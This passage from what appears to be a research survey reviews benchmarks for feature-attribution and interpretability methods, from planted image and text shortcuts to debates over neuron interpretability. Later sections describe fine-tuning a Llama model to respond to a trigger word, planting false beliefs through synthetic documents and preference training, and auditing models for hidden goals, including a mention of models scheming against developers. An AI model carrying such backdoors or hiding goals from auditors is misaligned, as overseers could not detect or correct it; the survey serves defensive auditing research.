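This fixes a problem that Zhou and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods on pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Their network was accurate on the background alone, so they treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the animal alone just as well. They make a similar objection to BAM, where a network could ignore a dog that predicts the scene and use the scene itself. The objection is right in principle, but Yang and Kim's removal check showed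 that their network did use the dog when it appeared in only one kind of scene.

The answer key also has to allow for a network using the absence of a feature. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct if it falls anywhere that images of either class could have been altered.

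They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species in images with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region, but none of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map that marked everything equally would place 40% there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP was also worse at finding watermarks that were harder to see, which are the ones people most need help finding.

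In another experiment they scrambled the labels less, so that both the bird and the alteration were useful. Shapley values then give a minimum for the alteration's share of the credit. Take a network with accuracy p. It scores p with the alteration available, whether or not the bird is, at most r with only the bird, and 0.5 with neither. Averaging what the alteration adds in the two cases, then dividing by the total improvement of p − 0.5, gives

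minimum share = (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect network this is 1.5 − r, so at r = 0.6 the alteration should get at least 90% of the credit. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the formula divides the network's accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides its output on one image.

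In the text experiment, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews with random labels and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, so it must have used these articles, since the labels were otherwise random. Its attention mechanism gave each word a weight, and many researchers read such weights as importance scores. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

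A second kind of model, which selects a few words and classifies the review from those alone, picked out the articles almost perfectly. It did worse when only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, because it also selected some from the other half.

Label scrambling guarantees that an accurate network uses the altered region, but the network may also use the rest of the picture. For example, it may compare a patch with the rest of the picture to judge whether the patch is unusually bright. The network can depend on the rest even though the label can't be predicted from it alone, just as y can't be predicted from the second input alone in Kindermans and colleagues' two-input model. Expecting close to 100% of the attribution inside the region is therefore too strict for brightness and hue, though more reasonable for watermarks.

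The attention result has a similar explanation. The network mixes information between neighbouring words before it assigns the weights, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect the "the" in front of it, which would still mislead a person reading the weights.

### Building the network to match

Even hand-set weights don't fully determine how much credit each feature deserves. *XAI-Units* derives its answer keys by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, which is awkward in one of its tasks. A network that predicts heart trouble should react strongly to a heart rate of zero, but Input × Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the input, gives any zero input no credit. Its error on the hand-built network for this task was 11.9, while most methods had none.

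Because *XAI-Units* also includes networks trained on the same tasks, it gives a rare chance to see whether a ranking survives the move from a hand-built network to a trained one. For seven attribution methods, the published average errors give these Spearman correlations between the two rankings:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Features that change each other's weight | 0.48 |
| Features that cancel each other | 0.52 |
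| Logical OR | 0.79 |
| Logical AND | 0.83 |

Seven methods ranked at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.5 about one time in eight, so the first two results are weak evidence of agreement. Only the network changed, not the data, and the trained networks were small. Some of the disagreement may come from answer keys that don't exactly match the trained networks.

The image tasks in *XAI-Units* use only trained networks, and the same problem arises. The images show shapes on textured backgrounds that don't predict the class. Three gradient-based methods placed about 95% of their attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network, but about 70% for a vision transformer. *XAI-Units* suggests that the transformer makes less use of local structure because it can combine information from anywhere in the image. The transformer may be using the background, or the methods may work less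 well on transformers, and the scores can't show which.

*XAI-Units* also has a language task. It fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama, Meta's language model, to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. One version reacts to the trigger more reliably. On that version, a method that removes each word in turn and records the effect put all of its attribution on the trigger, for a score of 1.00. On the other version it scored 0.08. Five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, though scores were much lower on the less reliable one. The trigger probably had little effect on that version's output, in which case the low scores are due more to a wrong answer key than to poor methods.

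### Letting the trained network define the answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two meanings of ground truth: the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence a particular model's output. They use the second. For a network f, an input x and a part S of that input, the true importance is

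importance of S = f(x) − f(x with S removed or changed)

FunnyBirds takes this approach, which they extend to three other kinds of data. The network no longer has to be accurate, because the key describes whatever the network does, including its mistakes.

The first kind of data consists of black-and-white silhouettes of the cartoon birds. The second represents each bird as a series of up to 1,251 numbers, which are the distances from a central point to points along the silhouette's outline. Removing a wing from the picture changes the corresponding stretch of the series. The third is a table with three columns, whose values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers one value by a single step.

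The main score treats the attributions and the true importances as distributions and adds up their overlap, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
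| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |

(LORE explains a prediction with rules learned from similar cases, and T-SHAP adapts Shapley values to time series.)

Most of the scores are poor, and the one excellent score, for the plain gradient, is misleading. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient, so the test nearly repeats the plain gradient's calculation. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline of zero rather than with a slightly lower value. They might well have beaten the gradient if the intervention had set each feature to zero.

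KernelSHAP's score on time series also depends on the set-up. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treated every time step as a separate feature and they gave it a simplified reference dataset to save computing time. On silhouettes, the choice of score matters as much as the choice of method. LIME has the least overlap with the true importances, but it ranks first (0.93 out of 1) on a measure of whether a map separates relevant regions from randomly chosen ones. It divides the picture into segments that distinguish the bird from the background, but then assigns importance to the wrong parts of the bird.

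If the correct answer is defined by intervention, a planted feature that the network ignores gets an importance of zero, as it should. But parts that can stand in for each other may all count as unimportant. For example, when a photograph contains two dogs, removing either one may not change the network's output.

### Certainty against realism

It is tempting to arrange these approaches on a single scale, with certainty about the answer at one end and resemblance to natural models at the other. They don't fit it very well:

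| Approach | Data | Network | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted graph shapes | Artificial | Trained | Where the shape is |
| Zhou and colleagues | Altered photographs and reviews | Trained | That an accurate network uses the altered region |
| *XAI-Units*, hand-built part | Artificial | Hand-built | The whole computation |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Artificial | Trained | The effect of one chosen change |
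| IDSDS | Photographs | Trained, then adjusted | The effect of removing one patch |

At the extreme, certainty does trade off against realism, because we fully know the computation only in hand-built networks, which resemble natural models least. But the traditional graph benchmarks are artificial and still leave doubt about whether the model uses the planted feature, while Zhou and colleagues get a firmer guarantee from real photographs. Certainty comes from a further step that ties the benchmark's answer to the network, not from artificiality alone, and some of those steps work with fairly natural data.

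Interventions can also be done on natural images, though artificial data allow cleaner and finer removals. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use artificial data because removing part of a natural image usually means inventing something to put in its place. IDSDS avoids much of this problem by training the network to handle missing patches, but this changes the network slightly and limits removals to a coarse grid.

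Using more natural data doesn't establish which features a trained model uses either. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules whose labels have known reasons, because synthetic graphs often lack real-world complexity. Those reasons describe the data and may differ from what a network learns to use, so a network trained on these molecules needs the same checks as one trained on synthetic graphs with planted house-shaped motifs.

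How much certainty to give up for realism depends on how fast results change as test cases become more natural. We can't estimate that rate from these studies because they use different methods, networks and scores. *XAI-Units* compares the same methods on the same task, but its trained networks are both more realistic and less certain to follow the answer key, so either difference could explain a change in ranking.

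## Do results hold when many features interact?

Most planted features predict the label by themselves, so a method has only one feature to find. A naturally trained network may combine several parts of its input, and a part that matters in one image may be irrelevant in another. If methods get worse as the network's rule gets more complicated, a good score on a one-feature benchmark is weak evidence about how they perform on naturally trained models.

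*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces SMERF, a benchmark that tests saliency methods on rules where the answer depends on several objects at once. For example, most people would expect a saliency map for a network that recognises baseball bats to highlight the bat, but the network might instead look for a batter and a glove.

### Seven rules for letters and boxes

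Each SMERF image has 64 × 64 pixels and shows white shapes at random positions on a black background. It may contain a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4 pixels. With three options for the letter (A, B or none) and two for each box, there are 12 possible combinations. Kim and colleagues label the images by one of seven rules and train a separate network on each:

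| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple | 0 for the letter A, 1 for B |
| Complex | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex | With the small box: 1 if the large box is also present, otherwise 0. Without the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex | With the large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0. Without the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B |
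| Complex | With the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex | With the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 |

They then test each network on new images of every combination its rule covers, to check that it learned the rule. For the rule that requires both boxes, they report near-perfect accuracy on all 12 combinations. Since they generate the images themselves, they can also change one object at a time and confirm that the output changes only when it should. This is more thorough than the checks in most benchmarks because it covers every relevant combination of objects.

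For each combination, an answer key lists the objects that a map should highlight and the objects it should avoid. If the rule requires both boxes and the image contains both boxes and a letter, the map should highlight the boxes and avoid the letter. The score is

focus on relevant objects = (attribution on relevant objects) / (total attribution)

A method succeeds on a combination if the share of its attribution that falls on the relevant objects is above 0.5. The rest may fall on irrelevant objects or the background, so a successful method always gives the relevant objects more credit than the irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues use this threshold as a rough dividing line between good and bad performance.

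### How the methods did on SMERF

On average, most of the methods did reasonably well on the simple rules. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and a related method called DeconvNet. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on every combination for both simple rules. (For this count, Kim and colleagues used the combinations that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects.)

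Even with a simple rule, scores fell as more objects appeared in the image. Adding a letter doesn't change the output of a network that detects only the large box, but every method moved some attribution from the box to the letter.

All the methods did worse on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time) only just reached 0.5 on average. GradCAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded on every combination for any complex rule, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes.

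Results varied widely between combinations, which the averages don't show. When the rule was to use the letter only if the large box was absent, most methods succeeded on images with just the small box and a letter, but they all clearly failed when the large box was present. In Kim and colleagues' examples, maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods, highlight nearly every object whichever rule the network follows, so someone who didn't already know the rule couldn't work it out from them.

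The same drop from simple to complex rules appeared in two larger image networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and in networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. However, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did better on the networks trained this way when the rule was simple.

Some of the failures may be disagreements about how to divide credit. For example, under the rule that compares the boxes when the small one is present and otherwise goes by the letter, the correct answer for an image with both boxes and a B is 1. The answer key credits the boxes but not the letter. But if both boxes were missing, the B alone would give the same answer. Shapley values include such cases in the calculation, so the letter gets some credit.

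The exact amount depends on how the network responds to a blank image and to the large box alone, two cases the rule doesn't cover. If the network outputs 0 for both, the letter and the large box each get half the credit and the small box gets none. A method that computed these Shapley values perfectly would then put exactly half its attribution on the boxes, and it would fail because passing requires more than half.

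This can't explain all the failures. When the rule simply requires both boxes, Shapley values give each box half of the credit and the letter none, which agrees with the key. Yet only one version of one method succeeded on every combination, so this rule provides the clearest evidence that interactions cause trouble.

### Natural backgrounds and the claim of an upper bound

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of baseball stadiums in place of the black background. The rules and shapes stayed the same, but the worst scores dropped further, to far below 0.5 for every method even on the simple rules. They conclude that SMERF gives a rough "optimistic upper bound" on how well a method would perform in more complicated real situations.

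Adding objects, making objects interact and using natural backgrounds each lowered scores in the SMERF experiments. Hesse and colleagues similarly found that attribution scores fall in deeper networks. But SMERF scores are an upper bound on scores for real images only if real images are harder for a method overall, and some of the differences between real and synthetic images may make real ones easier.

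Objects in SMERF and in photographs can differ in size. GradCAM's coarse maps can hardly keep their attribution within a box of 16 pixels, but they would work much better for a dog that fills a third of a photograph. GradCAM could therefore score lower on SMERF than on photographs, even if the network combines several parts of the photograph.

The black background probably also helps some methods more than others. The large box covers only 100 of the 4,096 pixels, so a method that gives a little credit to every background pixel scores badly. Methods that multiply by the pixel values, such as Integrated Gradients, avoid this if black is stored as zero. None of the four methods that did badly on the simple rules multiplies by pixel values. Replacing the black background with a photograph of a stadium removes this advantage, which may be why scores fell so much. Kim and colleagues found that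 random-noise backgrounds also lowered scores, so the drop may be due to busy backgrounds in general rather than to natural ones in particular.

The upper bound is best treated as a rule of thumb. SMERF gives good reason to expect that a method that does poorly with two boxes will also do poorly on more complicated scenes, but an auditor can't use it to determine how high the method could score on photographs.

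The methods' ranking held up better than their scores when the rules became more complex. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did well on the simple rules and stayed ahead on the complex ones, while the four weak methods did poorly on both. A researcher who tested only on the simple rules would have picked a fairly good method for the complex rules, but would have been far too confident in its maps.

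### Pixels that help to cancel noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, study a different interaction, which involves what they call suppressor variables. A suppressor variable is not statistically associated with the label on its own, but the model can use it to remove noise from a feature that is.

Suppose a camera records the brightness of an object and of the black wall behind it. Objects in one class have a brightness of 20, and objects in the other have a brightness of 30. The lighting adds the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 100, to both readings. If the object reads 75 and the wall reads 45, the object's own brightness is 30, which puts it in the second class. The wall's reading alone contains no information about the class, and the object's reading alone predicts it poorly, but the difference between them always identifies it. The wall's reading is a suppressor variable,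 as is the second input in Kindermans and colleagues' two-input model.

Clark and colleagues made grey images containing T- and L-shaped blocks and set four tasks:

- Linear. The network distinguishes a T near one corner from an L near the opposite corner, with the shape added to the background.
- Multiplicative. The positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background's pixel values.
- Moving shapes. The T or L can appear anywhere and at any of four rotations.
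- XOR ("exclusive or"). Both shapes always appear. The class depends on whether they are both light, or both dark, as opposed to one of each. Neither shape is informative alone.

Each task has three backgrounds: independent random noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing the noise creates suppressor variables. It gives neighbouring pixels similar values, so a pixel beside the T helps the network estimate the noise under the T.

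One study tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and no method was best overall. Networks with similar accuracy on the same task could also produce very different attribution maps.

Two of the methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came from Kindermans and colleagues' work on cancelling noise. They did well on the linear task but generally less well on the others, and they did worst when the shapes moved. They were still the best methods on XOR, probably because they tend to reproduce both shapes in full, and in that task both shapes are always present in the same places. A developer who tested them only on linear models would have expected them to cancel noise in more complex networks too.

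With smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on the moving shapes and XOR, even though it doesn't use the network at all. This casts doubt on the benchmark as well as the methods, because the shapes have sharper edges than the smoothed noise and a method can find them without explaining anything about the network.

The tasks also differ in shape contrast, which makes them harder to compare. Clark and colleagues raised the contrast until the networks were at least 80% accurate. With independent noise, the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the linear task and 0.575 in the moving-shapes task, about 19 times as much. They acknowledge that such conspicuous shapes aren't very realistic.

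Crediting a suppressor variable may not be a mistake. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is associated with the label, either statistically or by construction, so a map that highlights the wall is wrong by their definition. But the model uses the wall, just as the model in Kindermans and colleagues' example uses its second input, so a faithful explanation should include the wall.

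Clark and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that people often expect an explanation to show which features are truly related to the outcome. That is a reasonable goal for a doctor looking for signs of disease in a scan, but it differs from finding out what the network used. A method could score low on smoothed backgrounds because it correctly reports that the network relies on the background. XAI-TRIS is therefore better evidence about how often people would misread a map than about faithfulness.

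Clark and colleagues also warn that benchmarks like theirs may be too strict and could lead people to reject a method that works well enough in practice. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, call the scores on a similar benchmark optimistic. Neither team compared its scores with results on a fully natural task, so both are making educated guesses about whether the scores are too low or too high.

### Planted words

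Text allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant interacting words in real documents. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) starts from evidence that networks naturally learn rules based on interacting words. Networks that judge film reviews sometimes learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without "out of 10".

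Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in film reviews and online comments:

- Single word. One special word determines the label.
- Word in context. The special word determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- Ordered pair. When two special words both appear, their order determines the label.

Extra examples with planted special words increased the size of the original data by 20%. Some of the special words also appeared singly in ordinary examples, whose labels were left unchanged, so that for the two-word shortcuts one special word alone wasn't a clue to the label.

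Two checks show that the networks used the shortcuts. On new examples whose labels followed the shortcut, the networks were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so no other words in those examples could have helped predict the labels.

They compared two kinds of network. An LSTM is an older design that reads a text word by word, while BERT is a transformer that Google trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The score is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, looking at one word for the single-word shortcut and two for the others. These are the results for short film reviews:

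| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single word | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

(Integrated Gradients uses a placeholder for a missing or unknown word as its baseline, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.)

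All four methods score well, and similarly, on the LSTM with a single planted word. With two planted words, the plain gradient drops to about 0.5, which is what a method would score if it found one word and missed the other. In the online comments, a reader would have to read down to the 26th word in the gradient's ranking, on average, to find both words of the context shortcut.

On BERT, the plain gradient finds two planted words as easily as one, so interactions don't always make a method worse. The planted words didn't occur in the original data, so they may be easier to find than a natural combination of common words, but that was also true for the LSTM.

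The best method depends on the network. For the ordered pair, the methods rank from best to worst on the LSTM as Gradient × Input, LIME, Integrated Gradients, and plain gradient. On BERT, the order is plain gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient × Input. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is −0.8. With four methods, a correlation that low would occur by chance about one time in six, but the plain gradient also came first on BERT and last on the LSTM for the ordered pair in the other two sets of texts. Both networks used the planted words, so an incorrect answer key can't explain the reversal.

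The best method on the LSTM also seems to change with the shortcut. Integrated Gradients is ahead when a word needs context, and Gradient × Input is ahead when order matters. But LIME is only 0.03 behind in the first case and 0.07 in the second, and Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so either lead could be due to chance.

Details of how a method is set up can matter as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which researchers must reduce to one score. The scores in the table are the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If researchers average the numbers instead, positive and negative values cancel. For a word whose gradient is the list 3 and −3, the first calculation gives about 4.2 and the average is zero. Averaging reduced the plain gradient's score on BERT from 0.99 to about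 0.4 for the single word. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team had found only 12% to 13% of planted words in a similar test.

They recommend the plain gradient for anyone who uses BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of words determines the label. This recommendation is narrower than those of most benchmarks, and it is well supported because the planted shortcut is the kind of pattern the user is looking for. It gives little guidance for networks with other designs, including today's much larger language models.

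### What the impossibility theorem requires

Benchmarks can test only a limited number of rules. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that, for some methods, success on simple models doesn't guarantee success on richer ones.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. They see only the attributions and answer "rising" or "falling". Two numbers measure how reliable they are:

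- Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer across all the rising models under consideration.
- Sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct answer across all the falling models.

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. Always answering "rising" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Either way, the sum is 1. The theorem is that, however the person uses the attributions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

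The result holds under three conditions. The method must be complete and linear, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the small range being asked about. The models must be varied enough to include many piecewise linear functions, with any chosen behaviour inside that range. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition because every ReLU network is piecewise linear.

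An example with one feature shows why the conditions matter. The baseline is 0, the input is 10, and both models follow straight lines between the values shown:

| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 (input) | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 |

Because the method is complete, the single feature's attribution equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This is 3 for both models, so the attribution is the same even though increasing the feature from 10 raises model A's output and lowers model B's. If a model adds up separate functions of several features, linearity lets the same construction work for any of those features.

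Two linear models can't create this problem. If a straight line rises from 0 to 3 between the baseline and the input, it must still be rising at the input. A benchmark made only of linear models would therefore show no errors by complete and linear methods on this question, even if those methods fail on networks with bends.

The example contains no interaction between features, so the theorem doesn't depend on interactions. A synthetic benchmark could test for this failure with a single feature, as long as the model has at least one nonlinearity.

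The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely resemble A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by proving that these methods can also fail on average over a collection of polynomial models, which are simple enough to fall outside the main theorem. They also found failures in trained networks. The plain gradient avoids the problem for very small changes because it doesn't use a baseline, but it can be wrong about larger ones. They propose querying the model directly instead. For example, running models A and B at 9 and 11 is enough to tell which one is rising.

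Other proofs show that correlated features cause problems even in very simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't represent how a simple function with only one group of correlated features works. The paper presents its theorems as the opposite of Bilodeau and colleagues' result because they apply to such simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features together and proves that group scores can succeed in cases where separate scores fail.

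*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each model, so it isn't stable. A ranking that is the same for both models is unfaithful to one of them. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete.

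Stability matters if someone wants to learn about the data or expects the explanation to hold after retraining, though an auditor examining one fixed network doesn't need it. Still, correlated features are common in natural data, where neighbouring pixels and related words tend to vary together. Benchmarks with independent planted features omit this problem, even when their rules are complex.

### How entangled natural models are

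All of this matters more if naturally trained models combine features heavily. But researchers call two different things "entangled": an answer that depends on several parts of the input at once, as in SMERF, and a single neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

These properties can occur separately. A network that detects pneumonia from a hospital's watermark relies on one small part of the image, even if each of its neurons responds to several unrelated features. A network with one neuron for hulls, one for masts and one for water may still need all three to recognise a boat. Interactions between parts of the input directly affect feature attribution, while mixed neurons matter mainly for methods that explain a network's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders.

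Most recent evidence concerns neurons. Researchers long believed that neurons in naturally trained networks were badly mixed, meaning that a single neuron responded to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can look mixed for other reasons. For example, a network with enough neurons for all its concepts might still store them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

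In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. He treated the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity as separate "poles", so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

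IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata also reinterpreted the evidence from InceptionV1. One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which share a pointed, V-like outline, and it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. When Cammarata first studied the network's last layer, almost none of its neurons made sense. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret.

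If this is right, InceptionV1 is a good example of a naturally trained network that misrepresents the models people care about. Researchers took it as typical, and its messy neurons encouraged them to develop tools for untangling networks in general.

The 90% figure depends on a researcher's judgement of what counts as one job, and Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how many weak activations are included. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. But the blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the tools, the models and the standard all changed.

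Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. He also worries that researchers could understand much of what a neuron does and still miss a different role it might play in combination with others. Estimating each neuron's main role can't resolve this objection, which is important for safety because a rare role may matter most.

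In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested neurons by changing them in another Qwen model, which sends each word to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

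*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" whether the text concerns the writer of John's Gospel or John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts if we look only at the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

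This Anthropic work makes the older picture of arbitrary mixing less plausible. It also suggests that toy models with heavily mixed neurons may be harder to interpret than natural models in that respect, so a method for reading individual neurons could fail on such a toy model and still be useful on a natural one.

Even if most neurons have one job, a large model may combine a great many of them to predict a single word. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of normal. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to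 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

These counts still don't show how many parts of an input a natural model combines. Hundreds of thousands of neurons might all respond to one watermark. Researchers could measure interactions between parts more directly by removing two patches of a photograph, separately and together:

interaction = output with both − output without the first − output without the second + output with neither

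If each patch adds its own evidence to the output, the interaction is zero. SMERF's rule that requires both boxes gives an output of 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the answer "dog", the output is 0 only when both are missing, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Measuring all 120 pairs among 16 patches takes 137 runs of the network per photograph. The network would first need some training with pairs of missing patches, so that the holes themselves didn't cause errors. The results would help researchers judge whether SMERF's simple or complex rules are closer to what the network does with photographs, though they would miss interactions that appear only when three or more patches change together.

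## Are planted behaviours in language models easier to find than naturally learned ones?

Feature attribution explains one output at a time. People who audit a large language model often want to know something broader, such as whether it has a hidden goal or a habit that ordinary testing hasn't revealed. Researchers test methods for finding these on planted-behaviour models, which are language models deliberately trained to have a quirk. The literature calls them model organisms.

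These tests have firmer ground truth than most attribution benchmarks in one respect, because researchers can confirm that the model has the quirk by prompting it and reading its answers. The main doubt is whether the results extend to naturally learned behaviours. A quirk trained into a finished model using data about little else may be much easier to find than a habit the model picked up during ordinary training. This is the charge of false assurance applied to language models, and researchers have tested part of it by planting the same quirk in more and less natural ways.

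### How researchers plant a quirk and score the search

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data. It is narrow when nearly all the new data concerns one subject. One widely used quirk is a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, including that the oven should be at 450°F instead of 350°F, that the butter should come straight from the freezer, and that the recipe needs a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Researchers usually plant a quirk with one of three kinds of data:

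- Example conversations, in which an assistant shows the quirk.
- Synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and advertisements, which mention the quirk or take it for granted.
- Preference pairs, which give two answers to the same question, one with the quirk and one without. Training makes the answer with the quirk more likely relative to the other. The usual technique is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

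To score a method, researchers typically give its output to an investigator, now usually another language model, which guesses the quirk. A judge that is given the right answer then grades the guess. In some tests the judge grades the method's output directly, which is easier because the judge can look for a specific quirk.

### The argument that narrow fine-tuning is different

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, gave three reasons why results from narrowly trained models may not carry over. First, narrow data leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained. Training on cake documents, for example, doesn't penalise strange answers about tax law, so it can cause odd side effects that a broader mixture of data would have prevented. Second, if every training example is about cakes, training may make cakes prominent in the model's internal activity even when the conversation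 is about something else. Third, they suspect that narrowly trained behaviour is more fragile when the context changes.

Salience matters most for interpretability tests. Slocum wanted to use models with false beliefs as test cases for auditing, but the models sometimes brought up the false facts in barely related conversations, which made the audit too easy. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas then looked at the models' internal activity and found signs of the false facts before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Cloud and Slocum's team mixed the training documents with generic text, the new models still believed the false facts, but the facts appeared less salient.

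Cloud and Slocum also give reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. If researchers understand why a result occurs under narrow fine-tuning, they may be able to show that it would occur under other kinds of training. Some companies let customers fine-tune models narrowly, so the experiments are realistic for those models. Some dangerous behaviours might also be salient. A model that schemes against its developers might show signs of it even in unrelated conversations, so a test with a salient quirk would then be fair.

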